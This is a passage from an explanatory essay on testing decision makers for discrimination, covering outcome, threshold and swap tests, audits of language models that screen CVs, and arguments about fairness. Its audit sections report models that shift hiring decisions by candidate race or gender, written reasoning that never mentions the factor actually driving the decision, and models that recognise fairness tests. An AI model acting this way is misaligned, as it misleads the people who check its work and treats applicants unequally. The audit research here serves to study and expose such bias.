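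### Comparing decision rates

The simplest test, which researchers call a benchmark test, compares the lender's approval rates for each group. A gap alone proves little, because in the three-score example a reviewer with one cutoff and a calibrated score approved 50% of X and 25% of Y. Auditors therefore try to compare similar people, such as applicants with the same income, but a bad choice of controls can mislead them.

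One mistake is to leave out something the lender used, which causes omitted-variable bias. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a clean payment history and no one else, and the auditor can see only incomes. If 80% of X applicants and 60% of Y applicants with the same income have clean histories, she will find a 20-point gap in approval rates even though the lender applied the same standard to everyone.

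The opposite mistake is to control for a variable through which the decision maker discriminates, which can hide the discrimination. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders avoid minority borrowers by refusing loans in the neighbourhoods where they live. An auditor who compares only people from the same neighbourhood will miss this discrimination.

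*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* handles this by estimating each person's risk first and then comparing people at the same risk. In its example, the risk is the probability that a pedestrian stopped by police is carrying a weapon. The neighbourhood then matters only as far as it helps predict weapons. The auditor still needs most of the information the officer had, or her risk estimates will suffer from the first mistake.

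Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, went further and compared New York City defendants with the same actual potential for misconduct before trial. Nobody observes how detained defendants would have behaved if released. But the city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so if a judge released nearly everyone, the behavior of that judge's defendants would show each group's average misconduct rate. No judge was quite that lenient, so Arnold, Dobbie and Hull extrapolated from the most lenient ones. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants, and 4.2 points of that gap remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Controlling for criminal history and type of crime as well would have hidden 0.7 of those 4.2 points.

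This is good evidence of unequal treatment, but it doesn't show that the judges' payoffs depended on race. In the running example, a qualified X applicant has an 80% chance of a loan and a qualified Y applicant has no chance, even though the reviewer values their repayments equally. The New York study attributes the gap to both racial bias and statistical discrimination.

### Becker's outcome test and its flaw

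Gary Becker suggested looking at whether approved borrowers repay. If a lender demands more of Y applicants than of X applicants, the Y applicants it accepts should repay more often than X borrowers do. This outcome test doesn't require a list of controls or information about how refused applicants would have behaved.

Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and the reviewer knows each applicant's chance of repaying.

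| Chance of repaying | X applicants | Y applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 10 |
| 70% | 30 | 30 |
| 30% | 40 | 60 |

With her usual cutoff of 0.6, she approves 60 people from X, of whom 48 repay, and 40 from Y, of whom 30 repay. She uses the same cutoff for both groups, but the outcome test suggests that she uses a higher one for X, because the repayment rates are 80% for X and 75% for Y. X's rate is higher because more of its people are far above the cutoff. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality, because each group's repayment rate includes people whose approval was never in doubt. Among the applicants closest to the cutoff, 70% repay in both groups.

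The problem can hide which group is discriminated against, as well as whether discrimination exists. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes police who search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures could arise if officers search red drivers who are at least 30% likely to be carrying contraband and blue drivers who are at least 35% likely. The same figures could arise with cutoffs of 30% for red and 25% for blue, if guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in the blue group. Because a search is a burden, the group with the lower cutoff is treated worse, which means red drivers in the first case and blue drivers in the second.

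### Estimating the cutoffs

Simoiu and her coauthors address this problem with a threshold test, which estimates the cutoffs along with the distribution of risk in each group. They assume that each driver has some probability of carrying contraband, that these probabilities follow a curve from a standard family, and that officers search everyone above a cutoff. For each racial group in each police department, the records provide only a search rate and a success rate, but the model has three unknowns: the average risk, its spread and the cutoff. To make up for this, they assume that the average and the spread each combine a racial effect that is the same in every department with a departmental effect that is the same for every race.

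They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Searches of Black and white drivers succeeded about equally often, but the estimated cutoff for Black drivers was less than half the cutoff for white drivers. If the model is right, the outcome test got the direction of bias wrong in Raleigh. The estimated cutoffs there were 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. But officers found contraband in 16% of their searches of Black drivers and 13% of their searches of white drivers, which under the outcome test would suggest bias against white drivers.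 One likely reason for the higher success rate is that more of the Black drivers had contraband in plain view, and searches of those drivers raised the average.

The weak point is the assumed shape of the curves. Search and success rates can't confirm it, and a different shape could produce different cutoffs.

### Comparing people at the margin

Differences between judges let us examine borderline cases without assuming a shape for the distribution of risk. Suppose a court assigns cases at random to a strict judge and a lenient one, and each gets 100 white and 100 Black defendants. The strict judge releases 70 white defendants, 14 of whom commit new offences, and the lenient judge releases 80, 18 of whom do. The strict judge releases 60 Black defendants, 15 of whom reoffend, and the lenient judge releases 70, 17 of whom do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the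 ten extra white defendants account for four extra offenders, a rate of 40%, while the ten extra Black defendants account for two, a rate of 20%. Released Black defendants reoffend slightly more on average, but the judges are taking much bigger risks on white defendants in borderline cases.

*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) found this pattern in Miami and Philadelphia. Marginally released white defendants were 22 to 23 percentage points more likely to be rearrested before their cases ended than marginally released Black defendants. A simple comparison of averages suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants.

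This is strong evidence that the judges used different standards, but it doesn't establish that they valued the groups differently. A judge who cares equally about everyone but overestimates the danger from Black defendants will also detain too many of them. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang think this explanation is more likely. Both Black and white judges showed the bias, and it was largest among inexperienced part-time judges, who are the most likely to rely on stereotypes.

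A judge who uses race as accurate evidence, by contrast, should pass the test. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022), which studies pretrial detention in Chile, explains that the test detects dislike and mistaken beliefs together but does not detect accurate statistical discrimination. The test therefore misses one kind of unequal treatment, but it is suitable for checking whether a payoff is group-blind, as long as mistaken beliefs can be ruled out. The paper also describes a version for courts that don't assign judges at random, which uses defendants' predicted chances of release to identify the marginal defendants.

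### Combining the two simple tests

Many institutions publish only approval and success rates by group. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, show that these rates can be enough to test for discrimination if one combines the benchmark and outcome tests. One then concludes that a group faced a higher bar only if the decision maker approved its members less often and the approved members succeeded more often.

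In the table of loan applicants, a single cutoff gives Y lower approval and repayment rates than X. The benchmark test suggests bias against Y and the outcome test suggests bias against X, so the combined test is correctly inconclusive. If the reviewer instead requires Y applicants to be at least 80% likely to repay, she approves only ten of them, and nine repay. Y then has a lower approval rate than X (10% compared with 60%) and a higher repayment rate (90% compared with 80%), and both tests correctly indicate that Y faces a higher cutoff.

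The result assumes that as the chance of repaying rises, the share of applicants who belong to X either keeps rising or keeps falling. Under any single cutoff, X will have the higher approval and repayment rates if that share rises, and Y will if it falls. Lowering the cutoff for Y could only raise its approval rate and reduce its repayment rate. Y can therefore have a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate than X only if its cutoff is higher.

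Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people in searches and 32 against Hispanic people, and it was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The outcome test alone would have suggested bias against white people, relative to Black people, in about a third of the agencies.

The assumption can fail when the evidence about one group is better. In the earlier example of a test that was conclusive more often for X, a reviewer with a cutoff of 0.3 approved 70% of X and 90% of Y. About 71% of the approved X applicants were qualified, compared with 56% of the approved Y applicants. The combined test would indicate that X faced a higher bar, although the reviewer used the same cutoff for both groups.

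Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption with data on loans, law students, bail and police stops, and found that it held approximately. But their risk estimates came from incomplete records, so an auditor in another field should still ask which group the decision maker knew more about. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which adapts the test to peer review, has a good way to report the answer. It gives each verdict a breakdown value, which is how much more informative the evidence about one group would have to be before the verdict could flip.

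### Changing only the name

An auditor who can submit invented cases can test a decision maker more directly with a swap test. She submits two applications that are identical except for a name or another marker of group membership, then counts how often the decisions differ. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, trace the method to a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. Employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with distinctively white names about 50% more often than those with distinctively Black names. Researchers later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points.

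Any consistent difference means the marker affected the decision, because nothing else changed, but it doesn't show why. The reviewer in the running example approves an X applicant with a good report and refuses an otherwise identical Y applicant, so she fails the swap test even though her payoff is group-blind. The bank manager dislikes group Y but passes, because the files the manager receives contain no sign of group membership.

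A decision maker can also pass the swap test and still produce very unequal results, because the test holds everything except the marker fixed:

- The reviewer who saw addresses but not groups approved 40% of X and about 6% of Y. Changing the names would have made no difference.
- A health program that predicts costs without using race would give a patient the same score whatever race the file recorded, even if it underrated the needs of Black patients.
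- If a test is conclusive more often for X, a strict reviewer approves more of X even though she treats any given result the same way in both groups.

Swap tests are also impractical for some decisions, since nobody can send an invented defendant to a bail hearing. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* uses police records instead. Officers sometimes perceive the same driver as Hispanic at one stop and white at another, so researchers can check whether officers search that driver more often when they perceive the driver as Hispanic.

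### Swap tests on language models that screen CVs

Language models are well suited to swap tests because they can judge thousands of invented applicants without wasting employers' time. The audits of 2025 and 2026 mostly find that newer models don't favour white or male names, but their results differ on whether the models favour any other group.

Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications, based on about 6,000 real American job postings, and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest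 that later training to make models behave better first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. That may be right, but one model from 2023 isn't enough to establish a trend.

The gaps can be larger when the task looks more like real hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used real CVs from IT workers and told every model not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. When the prompt included the name, location and culture of a real company, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Averaged over four different instructions not to discriminate, the largest gaps were about 12 points, and with some individual instructions they reached 15. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Asking the models to reason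 first removed the racial gap, but it came back when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found almost no gaps between groups in five newer models. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They planned 36 comparisons between groups. Since one or two of these would probably look significant by chance, they used a stricter standard, and none met it. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black names 0.2 points less often than white names, and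 the margin of error included zero. When the models ranked several candidates, the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any racial or gender difference they measured, or larger.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Gao's team and Vohra and Ravikiran both tested Qwen3.5-397B, and Gao's team found that it favoured Black names by about one point. A gap of that size in one model out of five would move the average by only 0.2 points, which is at the edge of what the later audit could rule out. Vohra and Ravikiran also used short prompts, so they didn't test whether a company description would produce larger gaps in the same models.

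Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked all such applications as equal, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so recognizing the test may not explain the equal rankings. Spreading the names across applications of varying quality disguised the test much better, and the models then volunteered that it was a fairness or bias test only about 2% of the time.

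Small audits need particular caution. *AgentFairBench* (2026) compared selection rates in 34 combinations of model and task. In one, a Sonnet model selected 50% of the applications with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The ratio of 0.77 is below the four-fifths mark that American regulators use as a warning sign, but it comes from only 24 invented profiles. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that fixed thresholds like this often raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. For example, if a lender decided on 50 applicants from each group by tossing a coin, the two groups' approval rates would differ by ten points or more about 37% of the time.

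### Whether removing names is enough

Language models can often work out an applicant's background from the rest of a CV when the name is removed. Karvonen and Marks removed names from CVs and added membership of a college alumni group. The open models they tested favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory.

To test whether race was the reason, they measured how each model's internal activity differed between Black and white people in a separate set of texts. They then moved the activity to the midpoint of that difference while the model read each CV. This greatly reduced the preference for graduates of the Black colleges, so the models were probably responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations. The same method brought the gaps in the open models below 2.5 points in every setting, with a small loss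 of general ability for most of them.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore, varying only languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models they tested identified ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from languages, and gender nearly as well, mainly from activities and hobbies. Across 18 models, CVs with details typical of Chinese and white men tended to do best, and those typical of Malay and Indian candidates tended to do worst. The gap between the best and worst of the eight groups averaged six to seven percentage points, both in head-to-head comparisons and in the share of jobs for which a group's CVs got the top score.

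Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found that models could recognize a person's background without acting on it. They gave nine open models 620 CVs for professional jobs in Sydney, each listing English as the only language. The models identified the applicant's background 76% of the time, and 100% of the time when the clues were explicit. But any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates' scores was below 0.13 points out of 100.

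Language may explain part of the disagreement. When Tan and colleagues changed only the languages on a CV, all four models they tried chose the version associated with Chinese candidates most often. Chen and Xiao's design excluded that effect. None of the job descriptions asked for Mandarin, but a model might still treat it as a useful skill in Singapore. The gap would then partly reflect a judgement about the job.

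The answer format can also affect the result. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two CVs, the models usually picked whichever came first, and the results implied that minority candidates were selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. When the models were allowed to declare a tie, seven of the nine called at least 94% of the pairs equal. An employer should therefore test a model with the prompt, answer format and kind of CV it will use, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

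### Choosing a test

A swap test and a comparison at the margin can give opposite results for the same decision maker, because the swap test checks whether they used group membership and the comparison checks whether they applied different standards to different groups.

| Decision maker | Does swapping the group change decisions? | Do marginal approved applicants differ in repayment? |
|---|---|---|
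| Values groups equally, has accurate beliefs, sees the group | Yes, if group is useful evidence | No |
| Values groups equally, underestimates Y, sees the group | Yes | Yes, Y repays more |
| Dislikes Y, has accurate beliefs, sees the group | Yes | Yes, Y repays more |
| Cannot see or infer the group | No | Possibly, in either direction |

The last row may be surprising. In the running example with the group hidden, the reviewer approves everyone with a good report, and 80% of the approved X borrowers repay, compared with 50% of the approved Y borrowers. This gap arises because she couldn't tell that a good report meant a higher chance of repayment for X than for Y, but it makes her seem to have held X to a higher standard. An auditor should find out what the decision maker could see before interpreting a difference in outcomes.

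Someone checking whether a decision maker obeys a rule against using group membership should run a swap test and then look for proxies. To find out whether the payoff is group-blind, she should compare people at the margin, or use the combined test if she has only approval and success rates. If she finds a difference, she still has to separate dislike from error. She could ask reviewers to predict how applicants will do, as Uchida did with conference papers, or give them accurate figures for each group and see whether the gap closes. The method used in New York comes closest to testing whether equally qualified people have equal chances, whatever the cause of any difference.

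None of the tests on past records can detect a bad target, because they count success the way the institution recorded it.

### When the records don't show group membership

Many institutions don't record race or religion, and privacy law may restrict collecting this information. An auditor can still run a swap test, because she chooses the names. To test past decisions, she has to guess each person's group, for instance from names and addresses, and wrong guesses affect her results.

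Suppose the groups are the same size, the lender approves 50% of X and 30% of Y, and the auditor assigns 20% of each group to the other. If her mistakes are unrelated to approval, she finds that the lender approved 46% of the people she labels X and 34% of those she labels Y, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. If she knows the error rate, she can recover the true gap by dividing the one she finds by 0.6, which is 1 minus twice the error rate.

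But labeling mistakes are often related to approval. Suppose the auditor labels everyone in the north of the city X and everyone in the south Y, and the lender prefers northerners from both groups. It approves 55% of northern and 30% of southern X applicants, and 50% of northern and 25% of southern Y applicants. If a fifth of X applicants live in the south and a fifth of Y applicants live in the north, the true approval rates are 50% and 30%, but the auditor finds 54% and 26%. She measures a gap of 28 points instead of 20, and dividing by 0.6 would increase the error.

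*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* also describes methods that need no labels. One kind searches the data for the set of people on whom the model performs worst and tries to improve its results for them, but this set may be little more than a list of the model's mistakes, with no connection to race or sex. Another kind requires similar people to get similar decisions. Someone must first decide what makes two people similar, and a lender that counts neighbourhood as a relevant similarity could still practise redlining.

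Where the law allows it, a better option is to ask a random sample of applicants which group they belong to and keep the answers from the reviewers. Even a few hundred answers can show whether guesses from names and addresses make the gap look too large or too small. Some people will decline to answer, so the auditor should check whether the lender approved them at a different rate from those who answered.

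## Deciding whether group-blindness is enough for fairness

Suppose an auditor runs every suitable test on the lender in the running example and concludes that her payoff is group-blind and her beliefs are accurate. If she sees applicants' groups and uses a cutoff of 0.6, she still refuses all 32 Y applicants with good reports, including 16 who would have repaid. More data can't show whether that is unfair to them, because the answer depends on what she owes them.

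### Versions of the claim

The sufficiency claim is that a decision maker's decisions are fair to both groups if her payoff is group-blind and her beliefs are accurate. Accurate beliefs match the true frequencies among people who look the same to her, so her beliefs can be accurate even when her evidence is poor. The claim also requires that her payoff depend on the outcome that matters, not on a biased proxy such as the supervisors' ratings described earlier.

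People who argue about sufficiency often have a different claim in mind:

| Claim | Verdict on the lender |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency: a group-blind payoff and accurate beliefs make decisions fair | She is fair |
| Necessity: decisions can't be fair without a group-blind payoff | She meets this requirement, but may be unfair for another reason |
| Clearing the decision maker: someone with a group-blind payoff and accurate beliefs does nothing wrong, though the wider system may be unfair | She is not at fault, but the lending system may be |
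| Blind beliefs: a fair decision maker must also keep group membership out of her beliefs | She is unfair |

### One standard for everyone

The argument that group-blindness is enough for fairness starts from equal concern, which the lender shows by using one cutoff for everyone. If a Y applicant with a 50% chance of repaying is refused and asks why, the lender can say that she would also refuse an X applicant with the same chance.

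Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, treats a cutoff as a way of weighing people's interests. A court's cutoff, for example, reflects how the court weighs the harm of detaining a harmless person against the harm of releasing a dangerous one. If the court uses one cutoff for everyone, it gives those harms the same weight in both groups. Long concludes that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness.

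The three-score example supports this defence. The groups' false positive rates differed, but any applicant would have got the same decision if they had been in the other group with the same score. The defence is weaker in the running example, where a Y applicant with a good report would have got a loan if she had belonged to X.

The lender's equal concern for applicants may amount to equal indifference, since her payoff includes her own profit but not what a loan would do for the borrower. Ignoring everyone's interests is one way to treat people equally, but it isn't obviously fair.

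### The coin example

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a perfectly fair predictor can violate almost every statistical standard of fairness, even when base rates are equal. He imagines giving people coins at random and then sending them at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

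In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land as often as their labels imply, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
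| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads, among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Tails, among those predicted tails | 88% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |

The predictor ignores which room a person is in, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well. Hedden lists eleven statistical standards, and this predictor violates all except calibration. Its errors differ between the rooms because room B has more coins whose chance of heads is close to 0.5, not because it treats the people there worse. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten standards is necessary for fairness.

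This part of the argument works because a single counterexample refutes the claim that a standard is always necessary. But we can learn less from the counterexample about lending or bail. Random assignment guarantees that nothing about the rooms affects the coins. If someone split these 40 coins at random between two rooms of 20, exactly this arrangement would come up about once in 138 billion tries. Smaller differences would be common with so few people, but with thousands in each room, both the mix of coins and the error rates would be almost the same in the two rooms. A large gap between large groups therefore suggests that something connects group membership with the features, and in real life that connection may be unjust.

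Hedden accepts much of this. He says that race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and influences people's features, and that violating a standard may still be evidence of unfairness. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one reply goes further and argues that his reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and that the standards might even be necessary for some of them.

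As earlier examples showed, calibration doesn't reveal unequal noise. A small change to the coin example shows why that can matter for fairness. Suppose each room has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, but the labels in room B are too dirty to read. The best score for everyone in B is 0.5, which is calibrated because 10 of the 20 coins land heads. If a score of at least 0.6 wins a prize, 12 people in A win and nobody in B does. If the organiser could easily have cleaned B's labels but didn't, the 12 people in B with good coins have a reasonable complaint, even though the organiser values both rooms equally and has accurate beliefs.

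Calibration between two groups also doesn't ensure calibration in the smaller groups within them. Suppose 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 repay in both X and Y, but among those in Y with that score, 80% of the women and 40% of the men repay. A woman in Y can complain that the score understates her chances. Requiring calibration in every group a person belongs to would solve this, but only a perfect predictor could achieve it. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that calibration is necessary for fairness, since we don't consider a lack of it unfair bias in ordinary hiring.

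### Being judged by other people's records

The lender judges every applicant by an average over other borrowers, and couldn't predict anything without such averages. The 80% figure for X, for example, is an average over X applicants with good reports, a fifth of whom default. A Y applicant with a good report can object that the lender refuses her because of what other Y borrowers do, but that objection needs to explain why an average over a race or sex is worse than an average over people with similar payment histories.

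Perhaps the difference is that people can't control their race. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, offer an example against this explanation. One tool predicts reoffending from facts such as income and ZIP code. Another uses stress hormones and heart rate, which they suppose are reliable signs of an impulsive temperament. They think many people would find the second tool less troubling, even though nobody chooses their hormone levels. Others may find it more troubling, so the example is only suggestive.

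Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, gives a better reason. Using a visible trait as evidence of skill can preserve or widen the difference between groups, as in Coate and Loury's model. People have a reason to pay on time if a lender relies on payment history, but not if it relies on race.

That supports keeping group membership out of beliefs only in some settings. The diabetes model without race, for example, missed Asian patients who needed a test. Hedden considers a case in which the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. With equal numbers in the rooms, a predictor that ignored the rooms would give every coin a 20% chance, which is too high for room A and too low for room B. He is inclined to give up blindness in this case and keep calibration.

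### Compounding earlier injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) argues that even accurate decisions can wrong people who have already suffered an injustice. Someone compounds an injustice if she takes it, or its immediate effects, as her reason for doing something that leaves the victim still worse off. Hellman gives three main cases:

- Amy's partner has abused her, so she is more likely than other women to die during the next year. A life insurer charges her more for that reason.
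- Aliyah went to a poor school because the state distributed money unjustly. An employer rejects her because she lacks the skills the school should have taught her.
- Darnell earns less because employers discriminated against him. A lender stops relying on income and uses credit history, health and marital status instead, but discrimination may have affected all of these too.

Each decision maker could have a group-blind payoff and accurate beliefs. Better data wouldn't help Amy, since she really is in more danger. Hellman therefore separates injustices that make data wrong, such as biased performance reviews, from injustices that appear in accurate data, and greater accuracy fixes only the first kind.

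Hellman's principle gives the employer a moral reason not to compound an injustice, but stronger reasons can outweigh it, so she doesn't conclude that the employer must hire Aliyah. In the running example, the lender loses 0.5 on average by approving a Y applicant with a good report and 2.7 by approving one with a bad report. If past discrimination explains Y's lower repayment rate, and avoiding further harm to its victims is worth 1 per applicant, the lender should approve Y applicants with good reports and refuse those with bad ones. Hellman concedes that her principle may matter only in close cases.

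A lender may reply that she can't know why any particular applicant is a bad risk. Hellman answers that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason to avoid compounding injustice is weaker when injustice is a less likely cause. A lender may also say that she would lose business if she acted alone. An insurer that charged Amy the average rate and spread the cost over its other customers could lose them to cheaper rivals, so Hellman thinks a law may be necessary. It is harder to limit her principle to injustice than to answer these objections. If a parole board shouldn't hold a man's imprisoned father and brother against him, the reason may be that doing so would compound a misfortune, a possibility Hellman leaves open.

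Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, argues that some of the appeal of the principle against compounding injustice comes from a separate duty of proportionality. Loi and colleagues object that the principle cannot distinguish between cases that seem morally different. They compare two systems for sending out police patrols. One uses past crime records to predict where crime will happen. The other waits for a report of a violent crime, then looks for suspects in footage from cameras spread evenly across the city. If past injustice has concentrated crime in minority neighbourhoods, both systems send more police there, and innocent residents bear the risk of mistaken stops. Both therefore compound injustice, but the camera system seems less unfair.

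They explain that a camera would still provide good evidence in a just society, whereas many past crime records would not, because crime would no longer cluster in the same places. They propose asking whether evidence would keep its value without the injustice, and being more cautious about using it to impose burdens if it would not. Some crime records pass this test, such as records of pickpocketing in busy stations, because pickpockets would work there even in a just city.

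Suppose a hospital has a scarce drug that works less well in people with diabetes, and injustice has made diabetes more common in one group. The biological effect would exist in a just society, so diabetes passes the test and the hospital may take it into account. If the drug works less well for poor patients because they can't get to appointments or store it properly, poverty fails the test, and the hospital should offer transport or housing help instead of refusing treatment. Failing the test can strengthen the case for using evidence to help people, for example by offering diabetes prevention to those whom injustice has put at higher risk.

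The test gives a fairly clear answer for the lender. If discrimination is the only reason Y's base rate is lower, then without discrimination a good report would mean an 80% chance of repayment in both groups, and group membership would not help her predict repayment. Only the credit report passes the test, so she has a reason to use it and ignore group membership. At a cutoff of 0.6, she would then approve 32 more Y applicants.

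Loi and colleagues admit that we can't observe a world without injustice, but think that reasonable confidence about what it would be like is enough. They argue that eyewitnesses would still be useful in such a world, while ZIP codes probably wouldn't predict creditworthiness. A more serious difficulty is that much social evidence depends only partly on injustice, so a pass-or-fail test can hide large differences of degree. The diabetic patient may also wonder why it matters that the drug would work badly in a just world, when she might not have diabetes there. Hellman's principle handles that complaint better.

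### Inequality that follows group lines

Eidelson also thinks accurate selection can be objectionable, but he rejects Hellman's explanation. He is concerned about its future effects. When disadvantage closely follows race or sex, it feeds stereotypes and spreads through families, neighbourhoods and networks, so each person's bad luck makes things worse for others. Selecting the best candidates reproduces this pattern even if the selector never makes a mistake. Eidelson says the case for breaking up the pattern would be just as strong if it had come about innocently.

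Imperfect prediction makes the problem worse, because people from a disadvantaged group who would succeed tend to look less promising beforehand. In the three-score example, Y applicants were 42.5% of the people who would repay but only a third of those the lender approved.

The two objections have different implications for blindness. An employer who accepts Hellman's principle could weigh past injustice equally, whoever suffered it. A white graduate of Aliyah's school would have the same claim as a Black graduate, so the employer's payoff could still be group-blind. Eidelson's argument gives the employer a reason to value hiring members of disadvantaged groups in itself. He accepts that some equally disadvantaged people will get no help, because helping them would not weaken the pattern. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025)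 reports a similar demand among critics of algorithmic fairness, who want "affirmative" algorithms, not only ones that meet a formal standard.

### Responsibility for the evidence

Sufficiency is judged using whatever evidence the decision maker has, but decision makers often choose how much to find out. A college may know local schools well because it visits them every year, but know almost nothing about distant ones. Its beliefs about applicants from distant schools can be accurate on average even though the best of them look ordinary to it, like the people in room B with dirty labels.

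A group-blind payoff, as in the bell-curve example, may give the college too little reason to pay for better evidence. The college can reasonably reply that information costs money and that it can't investigate everyone without limit. But if a cheap second exam would give many qualified people a chance, declining to offer it looks as if the college lacks concern for them as well as information about them.

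Loi and colleagues discuss Lazar and Stone's principle that a predictive system is just only if no one could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones. On this view, the same gap in accuracy matters more when the group that suffers it faces deeper injustice. The second exam would easily count as such an improvement, since it takes nothing away from applicants the college already knows well. The principle doesn't determine how much money the college must spend, so that requires a separate judgement about cost.

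These cases show that group-blindness is not always enough for fairness. A decision maker can value groups equally and believe only what her evidence supports, yet still be at fault for collecting so little evidence. She may also have ignored strong moral reasons that her payoff leaves out. She is still cleared of prejudice, but fairness requires much more than that.

Even if the decision maker is blameless, someone else may still need to address injustice. Hedden compares fair prediction to congestion charging, which reduces traffic but can hurt poor drivers. A government could keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners, and it could likewise keep an accurate predictor and address injustice by other means. He accepts that this may be politically impossible, and that there can then be good reason to change or abandon a predictor that is fair in itself. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a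 study of vendor-controlled early-warning systems, argues that adjusting a system's statistics leaves the underlying injustice untouched. Both works imply that people should still look for injustice after a system passes an audit.

### Treating similar people similarly

Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors proposed a standard that compares individuals instead of groups. They called it fairness through awareness, in contrast to leaving protected attributes out. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, set out the formal condition. If h(i) is person i's chance of approval and d(i, j) measures how different i and j are for the task at hand, then

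|h(i) − h(j)| ≤ λ × d(i, j)

for every pair of people, where λ is a constant. With λ = 1, two applicants who are 0.1 apart may differ by at most 10 percentage points in their chance of approval.

The lender can violate this condition for reasons unrelated to groups. With a cutoff of 0.6, an applicant with a posterior of 0.59 has no chance of a loan, while one with 0.61 is certain to get it. To meet the condition, she would have to raise the chance of approval gradually as the posterior rises, using a lottery for applicants near the cutoff. That would lower her payoff, and some applicants would lose out to others who were slightly riskier.

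Whether the groups count as fairly treated depends almost entirely on the measure of similarity. If the measure uses only the credit report, an X applicant and a Y applicant with good reports are identical and must have the same chance. If it uses the probability of repayment, they are 0.3 apart, and with a large enough λ the lender may approve one and refuse the other. Someone therefore has to decide which measure is morally right before the formula can help. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a measure that reflects past privilege can reproduce unfairness. Hellman similarly argues that treating like cases alike does not help people whom injustice has made different from others.

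*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) identifies two formal limits. The condition requires nothing in particular for people who are far apart, and systems that each meet it can violate it when combined. Suppose two lenders independently give one applicant a 10% chance of a loan and a similar applicant a 20% chance. If the applicants are 0.1 apart and λ = 1, each lender meets the condition. But the applicants' chances of getting at least one loan are 19% and 36%, a gap of 17 points when the condition allows only 10.

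### Judging rules by their consequences

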